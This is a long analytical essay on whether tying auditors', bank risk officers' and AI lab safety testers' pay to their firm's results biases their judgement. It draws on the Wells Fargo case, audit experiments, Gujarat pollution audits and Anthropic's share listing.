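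The high earners at banks received variable pay equal to 98.5% of their fixed pay on average, up from 87.8% in 2023. The EBA breaks this ratio down by country but not by function, so its data do not show whether the 53 control staff were paid mostly in fixed pay, as the guidelines recommend.

If one of them earned €1 million with the average mix, about €496,000 would be bonus, and at least €248,000 of that would be paid in shares or similar instruments. A verdict that changed the bank's value by 0.1% would change the value of one year's share award by about €248. That is trivial for someone earning €1 million a year, but a 5% change would move the award by more than €12,000, and the effect would be larger for someone holding several years' awards.

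Forty-nine of the 53 counted as staff whose work has a material impact on the bank's risks. The special pay rules for such staff can require that pay be deferred and given in shares, and they forbid hedging. So rules designed to keep pay tied to the bank cover nearly all of the best-paid control staff at European banks, who are the most likely to judge the bank as a whole.

### The risk officer at Wells Fargo

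Wells Fargo, one of the 25 banks in the Federal Reserve's review, had one of the largest scandals in American banking within a few years of it. Under pressure to meet sales goals, thousands of employees opened accounts customers had not asked for, moved customers' money without consent, or told customers they could get one product only by taking others. The accounting firm PwC later identified about 1.9 million unauthorised accounts opened between January 2013 and September 2016. Lawyers for former executives have criticised the methods behind such estimates.

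The misconduct took place in the Community Bank, which ran the branches and was Wells Fargo's largest business line. Claudia Russ Anderson managed its risks as group risk officer from 2004 to August 2016. According to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) in the case against her, she reported to Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, from 2006 to 2015. She did not also report to Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer of the whole bank, until autumn 2013.

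Her written objectives were close to what the 2010 US guidance recommends. They required her to manage operational risk effectively and to provide "credible challenge" to the Community Bank's businesses, which meant questioning their plans seriously enough to change them. Such objectives protect a checker only if the person who assesses her work against them welcomes the challenge, and until 2013 that person was presumably Tolstedt.

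The OCC brought charges in January 2020, and the case went to a 38-day hearing before an administrative law judge. In January 2025 the agency's acting head, Michael Hsu, found that Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the unreasonable sales goals, set up effective controls, or report known risks to her superiors. He also found that she had given OCC examiners false or incomplete information in 2015, including a statement that nobody lost their job for missing sales goals.

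Much of the evidence concerned what Russ Anderson knew. In November 2013 the head of corporate investigations asked in an email whether they really needed a monthly report to tell them that they had "a systemic issue". She testified that the misconduct was a problem only in certain "hotspots". She also said she had not been concerned by the 3,477 employees who lost their jobs over the misconduct between January 2013 and January 2016.

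She denies the allegations. She told American Banker, in *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, that 5,300 dismissals over five years was not many for a bank with 6,000 branches, since it came to less than one per branch per year. She also said Wells Fargo's sales practices were no different from those of other financial institutions. The OCC treated her conduct as dishonest. But she would also have played down the reports if she sincerely believed that a large sales organisation will always have a few bad employees, and unconscious bias can lead a checker to believe this.

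The OCC also charged David Julian, the bank's chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who led the audit of the Community Bank. According to Banking Dive, the agency found that Julian had failed to plan and manage audit work that would have detected the misconduct and had not done enough to raise it with his superiors. Both men later testified that the problem had been systemic.

### How the penalties shrank

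The penalties rose sharply between the charges and the final decisions, then almost disappeared.

| | Sought in January 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Settled in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson, group risk officer | $5 million and an industry ban | $10 million and an industry ban | No fine and no ban |
| Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko, executive audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

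The amounts sought come from the charges the OCC (2020) announced. All three executives appealed the final decisions. The two auditors settled in April 2025, and the OCC (2025) also issued cease-and-desist orders against them. Russ Anderson settled on 22 October 2025, shortly before a federal appeals court was due to hear her case. She can work at a bank again if she gives its president or chief executive a copy of the settlement order.

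Her settlement replaced the January orders, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025), and both sides agreed to end the appeal. No appeals court will therefore decide whether the findings against her were correct. Her lawyers said the case never had merit. An OCC spokesperson called the action "warranted and fully supported" and noted that she had lost millions of dollars through clawback (taking back pay already awarded). The judge who heard the case, now retired, speculated that the agency had not expected the appeals courts to support it.

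### Would separate pay have helped?

The OCC's lawyers tried to prove that Russ Anderson had profited from the misconduct. They argued that her pay depended on the profits of the bank as a whole, and that the Community Bank's unsound sales model had increased both those profits and the value of her stock awards. They did not rely on a share of the Community Bank's own bonus pool, the kind of pay that banking rules aim to remove.

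Hsu rejected the argument, although he ruled against her on almost everything else. The lawyers had not shown that the illegal part of the sales model, rather than selling customers several products in general, had earned the bank extra profit. Elsewhere in the case, they had argued that the misconduct hurt the share price, which would have made her stock awards worth less. Hsu also rejected a second argument, that she had kept her job by behaving as she did. The bank dismissed her in February 2017, and he thought it very unlikely that she would have lost her job sooner if she had behaved properly.

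The ruling is weaker evidence about motive than it may seem. The legal test was whether she actually gained, but a checker can be influenced by a gain that never arrives. The lawyers' two claims about the share price can also both be true, because misconduct may support a bank's profits while it is hidden and damage them once it is known. Bad loans that a chief risk officer keeps quiet about can have the same effect.

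Separating her pay from the Community Bank's results would probably have changed little, at least if the OCC lawyers were right about where her money came from. The Community Bank was the largest business line, so its results strongly influenced those of the whole bank. Suppose, using invented figures, that she held $2 million in shares and that exposing the misconduct in 2013 would have lowered the bank's value by 3%. She would have lost $60,000, and no rule about business-line profits would have reduced that loss.

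The rules on who decides the bonus might have helped more. If Tolstedt had a say in Russ Anderson's pay, giving that decision to Loughlin or a board committee would have removed one reason for Russ Anderson to avoid confronting her. But a better reporting line was not enough on its own. The OCC found that Russ Anderson still did not properly report the problem to Loughlin after he became her second boss in autumn 2013.

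Executives outside the Community Bank also had the information. Two former chief administrative officers of the bank, Hope Hardison and Patricia Callahan, testified that they had believed as early as 2013 that the misconduct was systemic. Loughlin said he reached the same conclusion in the first half of 2015. Separating one risk officer's pay from business results could not have made these executives act sooner on what they already suspected.

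Separating control staff's pay from the bank's results would also have left the cause of the misconduct in place. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by Wells Fargo's independent directors traced the misconduct to a distorted sales culture and performance system, combined with aggressive management. Branch employees opened the accounts because they feared for their jobs and bonuses, and they would have had the same sales goals however the bank paid its control staff.

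## Do checkers judge more strictly when their pay is separated from the result?

Sometimes they do. In a laboratory experiment, people who oversaw a company's accounts reported most objectively when their pay included nothing resembling shares. In a field trial in India, a reform that included fixed pay cut false reports by about 80%, but it also changed who chose the checkers and whether anyone re-checked their work. The bank studies cited most often in this debate measure how much power risk officers have, not whether their pay is separate from business results.

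A clean test would change only the checkers' pay. Two groups would judge the same evidence, only one group would earn more from a favourable verdict, and the researcher would know the right answer. Real reforms seldom change pay alone. A bank that takes its risk officers out of the trading desk's bonus pool may also give them a new boss and more authority in the same month, and any of these changes could explain stricter verdicts afterwards.

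### Shares or cash for an audit committee

The clearest test of pay in shares against pay in cash concerns audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's financial reports. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also made them responsible for appointing and paying the outside auditor. US independence rules bar auditors from owning stock in the companies they audit, but many people think committee members should own stock so that their interests align with those of shareholders.

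Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009), in *Are Independent Audit-Committee Members Objective?*, tested whether stock-based pay biases audit-committee members' judgement. Participants in an experimental market played committee members under one of three pay schemes: no stock-like pay, bonuses tied to the wealth of the company's current shareholders, or bonuses tied to the wealth of its future shareholders.

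Shareholders who are about to sell and the investors who buy from them benefit from opposite errors in a company's reports. Suppose a share is really worth $100. If a flattering report raises the price to $120, the sellers gain $20 a share at the buyers' expense. If a gloomy report lowers the price to $80, the buyers gain $20 a share at the sellers' expense. A committee member should therefore prefer the flattering report if their bonus follows the sellers' wealth, and the gloomy one if it follows the buyers' wealth. Only a member with neither bonus has no financial reason to prefer an error.

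In the experiment, members with a link to current shareholders biased their reports in those shareholders' favour at the expense of future ones, and members with a link to future shareholders did the reverse. Members without stock-like pay were the most objective. Magilke and colleagues could observe this directly, whereas studies of real companies must rely on rough signs of independence, such as whether a director comes from outside the firm.

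This experiment isolates the form of pay better than any of the field evidence does. Banking rules such as the EU directive allow a risk officer to receive shares in the whole bank, yet in the experiment, pay linked to the value of the whole company produced the bias. The experiment is less useful for estimating how large the bias would be in practice. One person's report can substantially change investors' wealth in a small experimental market, while a real committee member shares the decision with other directors, and managers and auditors have usually shaped the accounts before the committee sees them.

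Evidence from real companies supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. *Does Equity Compensation Compromise Audit Committee Independence?* (Lynch and Williams, 2012) found more earnings management at companies that paid audit committee members partly in stock options. Earnings management means using accounting choices to make profits look better or smoother than they were. Options give committee members an especially strong reason to tolerate it. An option to buy a share for $90 yields a gain of $10 when the share price is $100. If flattering accounts raise the price by 10%, to $110, the gain doubles to $20.

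However, companies choose how to pay their directors. Managers who like aggressive accounting may also like options, and a fast-growing company may use more of both for reasons unrelated to the committee's judgement. The correlation could therefore appear even if options had no effect on the committee.

### Being paid by a company and being chosen by it

A checker may also go easy on a company out of gratitude or dependence, even if the fee doesn't depend on what the checker reports. *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, an experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, separates who pays the checker from who picks the checker, since the same party usually does both. Social audits are inspections of how responsibly a supplier treats its workers and others, and big brands often ask their suppliers to undergo them.

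Participants, most of them about 20 years old, played either firms or auditors. Each firm was either good or bad. The auditor saw incomplete evidence of which it was, then reported it as one or the other. The auditor's fee was always 60 tokens. In one version the firm both chose and paid its auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did neither. To make the payment noticeable, the researchers had firms click a button to pay while the auditor watched a screen with a message to wait for the money.

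In the first study, 100 auditors each played six rounds. The shares of favourable reports below come from the online appendix by Pensamiento and Valdés.

| The firm's role | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid the auditor | 74% | 69% |
| Only paid the auditor | 60% | 64% |
| Neither | 64% | 62% |

Auditors were more lenient when the firm had chosen them, but not when it had only paid them. Pensamiento and Valdés call this good news for companies that cannot easily change who pays. But the first study had about 33 auditors in each group, so a small effect of payment could have gone unnoticed.

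The second study's results were less clear, because the overall differences were small enough to be due to chance. The effect of being chosen by the firm appeared mainly when the evidence made a bad firm more likely than a good one. In those cases, auditors still reported the firm as good 42% of the time if it had chosen them, compared with 20% if it had only paid them and 21% if it had done neither. When the evidence favoured the firm, auditors in all three versions reported it as good 84% to 89% of the time.

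The auditors also estimated how likely the firm was to be good, and those the firm had chosen gave no higher estimates than the others. They were more lenient mostly when they thought the firm was probably bad, and the leniency was strongest among those who said they felt an obligation towards it. Pensamiento and Valdés therefore attribute the leniency to reciprocity, the wish to return a favour. In the simulated company sales that Moore and colleagues ran, by contrast, agents for the two sides came to hold different private opinions of the same company. The results may differ because those agents had spent time arguing for a client, whereas the auditors had only been chosen by one.

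Where firms could choose their auditor, 85% said they preferred one with a record of favourable reports. The first firm to choose in each group got such an auditor more often than chance would predict. Auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time were matched with that firm in 65% of cases, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors. Over many rounds of hiring, a preference like this could fill a profession with lenient checkers without changing any individual's judgement.

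The experiment shows that auditors can be lenient even when they are paid a flat fee. It cannot show how tying pay to the verdict would affect their judgments, because no auditor was paid that way.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest field evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution from the plant's chimneys and drains, and sends its report to the state pollution regulator.

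Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors and plants told them that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants in the study that stayed under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

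Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
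- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and real pollution in both groups, including levels of particulates (fine dust and soot in the air).

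| Readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| In the auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In the engineers' re-measurements | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported nearly three quarters of plants as just under the limit, a result that showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The new system greatly reduced the clustering just under the limit but did not end it.

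Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system lowered that by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5%. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest plants had reduced their pollution the most, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

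Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and still found higher, more truthful pollution readings at the plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The result also suggests that the leniency was deliberate, because a firm that measures properly at one plant and makes up numbers at another knows what it is doing. Better incentives can be expected to reduce leniency of this kind.

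It is unknown how much of the improvement came from the flat fee, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues say the experiment cannot separate the effects of its parts. The accuracy figures date from the end of the second year, when all four changes were in force. Non-experimental evidence in the paper suggests that the accuracy payments had an effect of their own.

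They also argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody re-checks the readings, a plant can undo the effect of a generous flat fee by paying the auditor on the side. If plants still choose their auditors, re-checking gives auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And random assignment does little if the fee does not cover the cost of taking the readings. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky that supports the first point. It found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

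The higher fee was nearly twice what plants normally paid, but most of the extra money paid for measurements that auditors had previously skipped. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. Gratitude for the higher fee therefore explains less of the result than the size of the fee might suggest.

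For a bank or a lab, the trial is strong evidence that a thorough reform of checkers' incentives can work. But it provides little support for changing only how they are paid, since that would omit or only partly include three of the trial's four changes.

### What the bank studies measure

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), a study of risk officers at banks, found that banks with stronger risk management had smaller losses on their worst days. It used details collected by hand from the public filings of 72 large American banking groups between 1994 and 2009. These groups held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

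They combined six facts about each group into an index. Four are about the chief risk officer: whether the group had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are about the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

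Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical figure was 4.7%. In the simplest comparison, a bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% lower tail risk, which would turn a fall of 4.7% into one of about 4.4%. Comparing each bank with itself in other years gave a reduction of 13.2%, which would make the fall about 4.1%. Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

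This index reflects a risk officer's standing but gives almost no information about whether their pay is separated from business results. A chief risk officer whose bonus came entirely from the trading desk's profits could score as well as one on a fixed salary if their total pay was the same. The pay comparison also leaves out the risk officer's shares and options, which tie their pay to the whole firm's results.

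The measure is rough even for relative pay. American companies have to publish the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, and the chief risk officer was among them in 20.5% of the yearly observations. For most of the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli used a figure slightly below the pay of the fifth-highest-paid executive. If the bank had no chief risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay where it was available. They point out that this probably overstates the pay of weak risk officers, which makes a link with lower risk harder to find.

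It is also uncertain whether strong risk management caused the lower losses. A bank whose directors dislike losing money may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this idea. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did, which suggests that banks tend to keep their way of doing business. Further statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole relationship between risk management and losses, but Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the two explanations are very difficult to tell apart.

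Bank size also complicates another of their results. Banks with a higher index seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities during the crisis, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009), in *Financial regulation and securitization*, studied American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. The lenders made these loans in order to sell them on, so they had less reason to care whether borrowers would repay. Stronger risk management departments partly offset this problem. The study measured a risk manager's power by pay alone, using what Ellul and Yerramilli describe as the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. Lenders where this share was larger had fewer defaults.

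A risk manager who earns a large share of top pay is likely to have a large say in decisions, and a lender that pays its risk manager so well may already have been careful. Neither study shows whether the same officers would have been stricter with a different mix of salary, bonus and shares. If anything, they support the Financial Stability Forum's warning about underpaying control staff. A bank that removed its risk officers' bonuses without raising their salaries would separate their pay further from business results, but they would score lower on both measures.

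Keys and colleagues also found that loans were better where mortgage brokers had to keep a personal stake in how the loans turned out. This finding is compatible with the audit committee experiment because brokers and checkers do different work. A stake in the loans gives a broker a reason to refuse borrowers who will not repay, while a stake in a company's share price gives a checker a reason to want good news, at least until the checker sells the shares.

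### Two teams in one firm

Banking rules try to keep a checker at a distance from one part of the firm while both remain inside it. In research on credit rating agencies summarised by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang studied a closely similar separation at one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, the repackaged loans at the centre of the 2008 crisis. A team close to the agency's commercial side gave the ratings, and an internal surveillance team made its own assessments. The surveillance team was more accurate, and differences between the two teams' assessments predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade.

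Both teams worked for the same agency, so its overall profits cannot easily explain why one did better. That is encouraging for the approach banks take. But the teams had different tasks and different contact with clients, so any difference in their pay is only one possible cause.

Another comparison in the same summary suggests that the interests of the whole firm also matter. Strobl and Xia looked at companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Moving an analyst to another department of that agency would not remove the agency's interest in keeping the client.

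The United States tried this separation for stock analysts. Analysts at large brokerages recommend shares to investors, while investment bankers at the same firms earn fees from the companies that issue the shares. After the dot-com crash, investigators found that some analysts had publicly praised companies they privately thought were bad. In 2003 ten large firms settled with regulators. New industry rules stopped investment bankers from deciding analysts' pay and banned paying analysts bonuses for specific banking deals. In 2015 the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, replaced these rules with Rule 2241, which kept both bans and requires a committee without investment bankers to approve analysts' pay each year.

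The rules still allow an analyst's pay to depend partly on the firm's total investment banking revenue, as long as the research report discloses it. In a survey of 365 analysts that Brown, Call, Clement and Sharp published in 2015, 44% said that their success at generating underwriting business or trading commissions was very important to their pay. The rules were supposed to separate analysts from underwriting, the work of selling a company's new shares.

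The question behind that figure combined underwriting with trading commissions, which the firm earns when clients buy and sell shares. The rules do not forbid paying analysts for bringing in trades, so the figure does not mean that 44% of analysts were breaking them. Industry knowledge mattered more to their pay than either. Still, an analyst whose bonus shifts from banking deals to trading commissions has exchanged one commercial interest for another. Because the survey was about pay, it does not by itself show whether recommendations became stricter after 2003.

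### From accounts and chimneys to AI models

A safety tester who holds shares in a frontier lab is in much the same position as the participants in Magilke and colleagues' experiment whose bonuses followed the wealth of current shareholders. If the tester can sell soon, they can profit from a reassuring interpretation that supports the share price, even if the truth comes out later. The tester should therefore be biased in the same direction as those participants, but perhaps less strongly, because testers may care a good deal about safety for its own sake, while participants in an experiment have no such reason to care about an imaginary company's accounts.

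The effect of shares that vest in several years is harder to predict. In the experiment, participants linked to future shareholders tended to report too pessimistically, because a low price today was good for future buyers. A tester who already holds a fixed number of unvested shares does not benefit from a low price today in this way. As with a chief risk officer's deferred shares, the effect depends on whether bad news is likely to come out before the tester can sell.

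The Gujarat result applies best to the parts of a tester's work that others can repeat. In Gujarat, an engineer could check an auditor's reading by putting a second probe in the same chimney. A second team can likewise run the same tasks on the same model and count how many the model completes. A tester who left out failed safeguards or ran too few attempts would risk being caught, as auditors who misreported did in Gujarat.

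Interpretation is harder to check by repeating a test. A second team that repeated the unclear biological weapons test would probably get the same mixed results and would still have to decide what the model's failures meant, which no instrument can measure. It could also have the same bias as the first team, particularly if its members own the same shares. So an improvement of 80% is too much to expect for release decisions that depend on judgement. Many of the Gujarat auditors had been inventing numbers, which left a lot of room for improvement, whereas a conscientious tester who reads ambiguous evidence too favourably has less to correct and finds the error harder to notice.

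Leniency also appeared mainly when the evidence was unfavourable. In the second study of social auditors, how an auditor got the job made almost no difference when the evidence favoured the firm, but doubled the rate of favourable reports when it did not. If testers behave similarly, a lab that compared testers with and without shares across all its models might see hardly any difference, because most results would be reassuring and both groups would report them that way. The difference would appear in the few cases where a model did something alarming, which are the cases the lab employs testers for.

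If a lab replaced its testers' shares with salary, managers who want to release a model would still decide which testers to hire, promote and give important assignments. The social auditors earned the same fee however they reported, yet being chosen was enough to make them more lenient. In Gujarat, the plants lost the power to choose their auditors at the same time as they lost the power to pay them. A tester on a fixed salary would still have a reason to be lenient if their next promotion depended on the head of the product team.

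## How are AI safety testers paid, and what can a release decision cost them?

Frontier labs pay safety testers partly in shares, as they do most of their staff. If a tester holds $3 million in shares and delaying a model lowers the company's value by 5%, the delay costs the tester $150,000. By comparison, the team head in the bank example lost €10 by refusing a €10 million trade.

The lab figures are also invented, but readers can now roughly check them against public documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and had to publish details of its ownership and pay. Much less is public about its rivals, OpenAI and Alphabet's Google DeepMind.

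### Who tests and who decides

Anthropic's own staff test its models. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access to its models and staff, according to its chief executive's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's rules for managing severe risks. The version in force since July 2026 covers risk reports on the company's models and outside reviews of those reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the policy committed Anthropic from the start to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

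Two co-founders have held the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took it over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024. Under the version of the policy then in force, the chief executive and the officer together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release.

Both decision-makers therefore had a very large financial stake in the whole company. Each of the seven co-founders owns between 231 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% to 1.5% of the company, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Each stake was worth about $19.9 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. Kaplan's position resembles that of a chief risk officer who helped found the bank and still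 owns more than 1% of it.

Anthropic does have one body without such a stake. The company's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed before the listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust of "financially disinterested trustees" who can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. These trustees resemble the supervisory board members who, under the European guidelines, should receive only fixed pay. But they do not vote on individual releases, and the directors they choose may own shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists non-founder directors among those who could sell stock on the first day of trading.

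The trustees' power also has limits. The co-founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and employees receive another special class of stock with a vote on a few matters. On the commentator Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Neither special class pays its holders anything, but the holders also own ordinary shares or rights to ordinary shares.

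Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes the first judgement and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders, overseen by a safety committee of the board, accept or reject the recommendation. OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors held no equity, but it has since restructured. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, plans for dangerous capabilities go to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Employees sit on these bodies, and Google commonly pays its employees partly in Alphabet shares.

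Neither framework describes anything like a chief risk officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive in charge of risk, three other companies scored 25%, and the rest, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more in practice.

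The lab whose risk officer role is best documented has therefore given that role to people with some of the largest personal stakes in the company. A rule about testers' pay would not cover them unless it also applied to the executives who receive the testers' advice.

### What Anthropic's staff hold

Anthropic's registration statement gives detailed pay figures only for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Each earned a salary of $654,167 in 2025. According to Gerut, they also received stock and options valued in the filing at about $13 million, so equity made up more than 90% of their pay.

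Equity has since become an even larger part of the Amodeis' pay. Their salaries rose to $1.4 million in July 2026, but each also received about 2.9 million restricted stock units that year. Each unit is a promise of one share once the holder has worked for a set time. At $83 a share, each person's units were worth about $244 million. If they vest over four years, each of the Amodeis will get about $61 million a year in shares, more than 40 times their salary. Anthropic says it pays all its co-founders equally, and Gerut found that the other five hold matching numbers of options and of units due to vest by late November. Kaplan has therefore probably received the same awards.

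No such figures exist for safety testers, but Anthropic's company-wide totals give some idea. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares that staff can buy through options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units. At $83 a share, these total $232.5 billion, an average of about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees.

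This average is a poor guide to what any one tester holds, because early employees hold far more than recent ones and the prospectus does not show how the awards are distributed. Fore, citing CNBC, reported that at least 400 early employees would be worth $100 million or more. Firoz (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*, put that group at 600. If Firoz's total of 5,100 millionaires is right and most of them still work at the company, nearly every employee has a stake of at least $1 million, and a tester with $3 million would hold far less than the wealthiest employees.

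Most of Anthropic's options hardly differ from shares, although options usually make a holder more sensitive to bad news. Staff pay an average of $2.91 to buy a share, so at a share price of $83 they gain $80.09. A 20% fall in the share price reduces that gain by about 21%. Someone hired recently may have a much higher purchase price. If it were $60, the same fall would reduce the gain by 72%, from $23 to $6.40.

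The clearest public figure for OpenAI comes from a December 2025 job advertisement, which offered $555,000 a year plus equity for a head of preparedness, who leads the company's work on testing for severe risks. The advertisement did not give the size of the equity award. If the award only equalled the salary in each of four years, it would total $2.2 million, so the $3 million example is also reasonable for a senior tester at OpenAI.

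Some testers may also have built models earlier in their careers at the same company. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These employees keep the shares they earned while building models. If the company changed the pay only for new safety work, the value of those shares would still rise and fall with the success of the next release.

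### What the listing changed

Before the listing, Anthropic's staff could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described one planned in February. By November the listing price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If the company issued no new shares in between, a holding worth $3 million at the listing would have been worth about $700,000 in February.

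A tester's stake now has a price that changes every trading day, so a tester who recommends a delay can check the price on the morning of the announcement. Before, the tester might have waited months for a new valuation, which would also have reflected everything else that had happened at the company. The daily price doesn't strengthen the link between a tester's verdict and their own wealth, but it makes that link much harder to ignore.

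OpenAI's staff are not yet in this position. In *AI*, a newsletter article on Anthropic's filing, Parekh (2026) expected OpenAI to list its shares in 2027. Alphabet has been listed since 2004, so Google DeepMind's staff have always been able to see a daily price for their shares.

Anthropic's staff still cannot sell all their stock, because lock-up agreements stop existing shareholders from selling for a time after a listing. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. By MarketWatch's count, the first-day allowance covered up to 315 million shares, and further batches can be sold over the following year.

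Suppose the tester's $3 million is all in vested shares. The tester could sell $300,000 on the first day and $1.05 million after the results, while $1.65 million would stay locked up for longer. Even if the tester had sold as much as possible, a release decision in December 2026 would affect the remaining $2.7 million. Unvested restricted stock units cannot be sold, and EconoTimes reported that none of the 1.03 billion units had met their service condition by the day of the listing.

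US law also forbids employees to trade on important information that their company has not published. Information counts as important if a reasonable investor would probably want it before buying or selling. A refused trade of €10 million would hardly ever meet that test at a large bank, but an unpublished result that could delay a lab's main model might well meet it. A tester who knows of such a result may have to wait until it is public before trading, and accept any change in the share price that follows.

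The law therefore deters a tester from hiding an alarming result and selling before it comes out. It does less about unconscious bias, because a tester who has sincerely decided that an ambiguous result is harmless will not think there is anything to disclose and may sell in good faith.

Testers can still sell shares through a trading plan, as long as they have no important unpublished information when they set it up. The plan then sells the shares on fixed dates, whatever later tests show. Ordinary employees must wait at least 30 days between setting up a plan and the first sale. A plan would suit a tester who wants to reduce a conflict of interest, but someone who tests one unreleased model after another may seldom be allowed to set one up.

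### What a delay could cost

The table multiplies holdings at Anthropic's listing price by three possible falls in the company's value. Only the first row is invented.

| Holder | Value of holding | Company loses 1% | Company loses 5% | Company loses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester in the example | $3 million | $30,000 | $150,000 | $600,000 |
| Average across Anthropic's staff | $43.9 million | $439,000 | $2.2 million | $8.8 million |
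| Early employee | $100 million | $1 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Co-founder | $19.9 billion | $199 million | $995 million | $4 billion |

The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, although the pledges are not legally binding. If Kaplan keeps his pledge, a 1% fall in the stock's value would cost him about $40 million and the causes he supports about $159 million. Both losses could matter to someone who cares about those causes.

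The percentages are harder to document than the holdings. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 1% of Anthropic is worth $15 billion, nearly as much as the $16.8 billion in revenue Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter of 2026. A 5% fall would be $75 billion, more than a year's revenue at that quarterly rate.

A short delay would cost much less than this if it only postponed sales. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by a third, and a six-week delay postpones the increase. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8 billion, so Anthropic would lose a third of that, or $2.6 billion. Even if all of it were profit, the loss would lower the company's value by only 0.17% and cost the tester about $5,000. A four-month delay would cost the tester about $15,000 on the same assumptions. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic had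 held back its Mythos model for that long.

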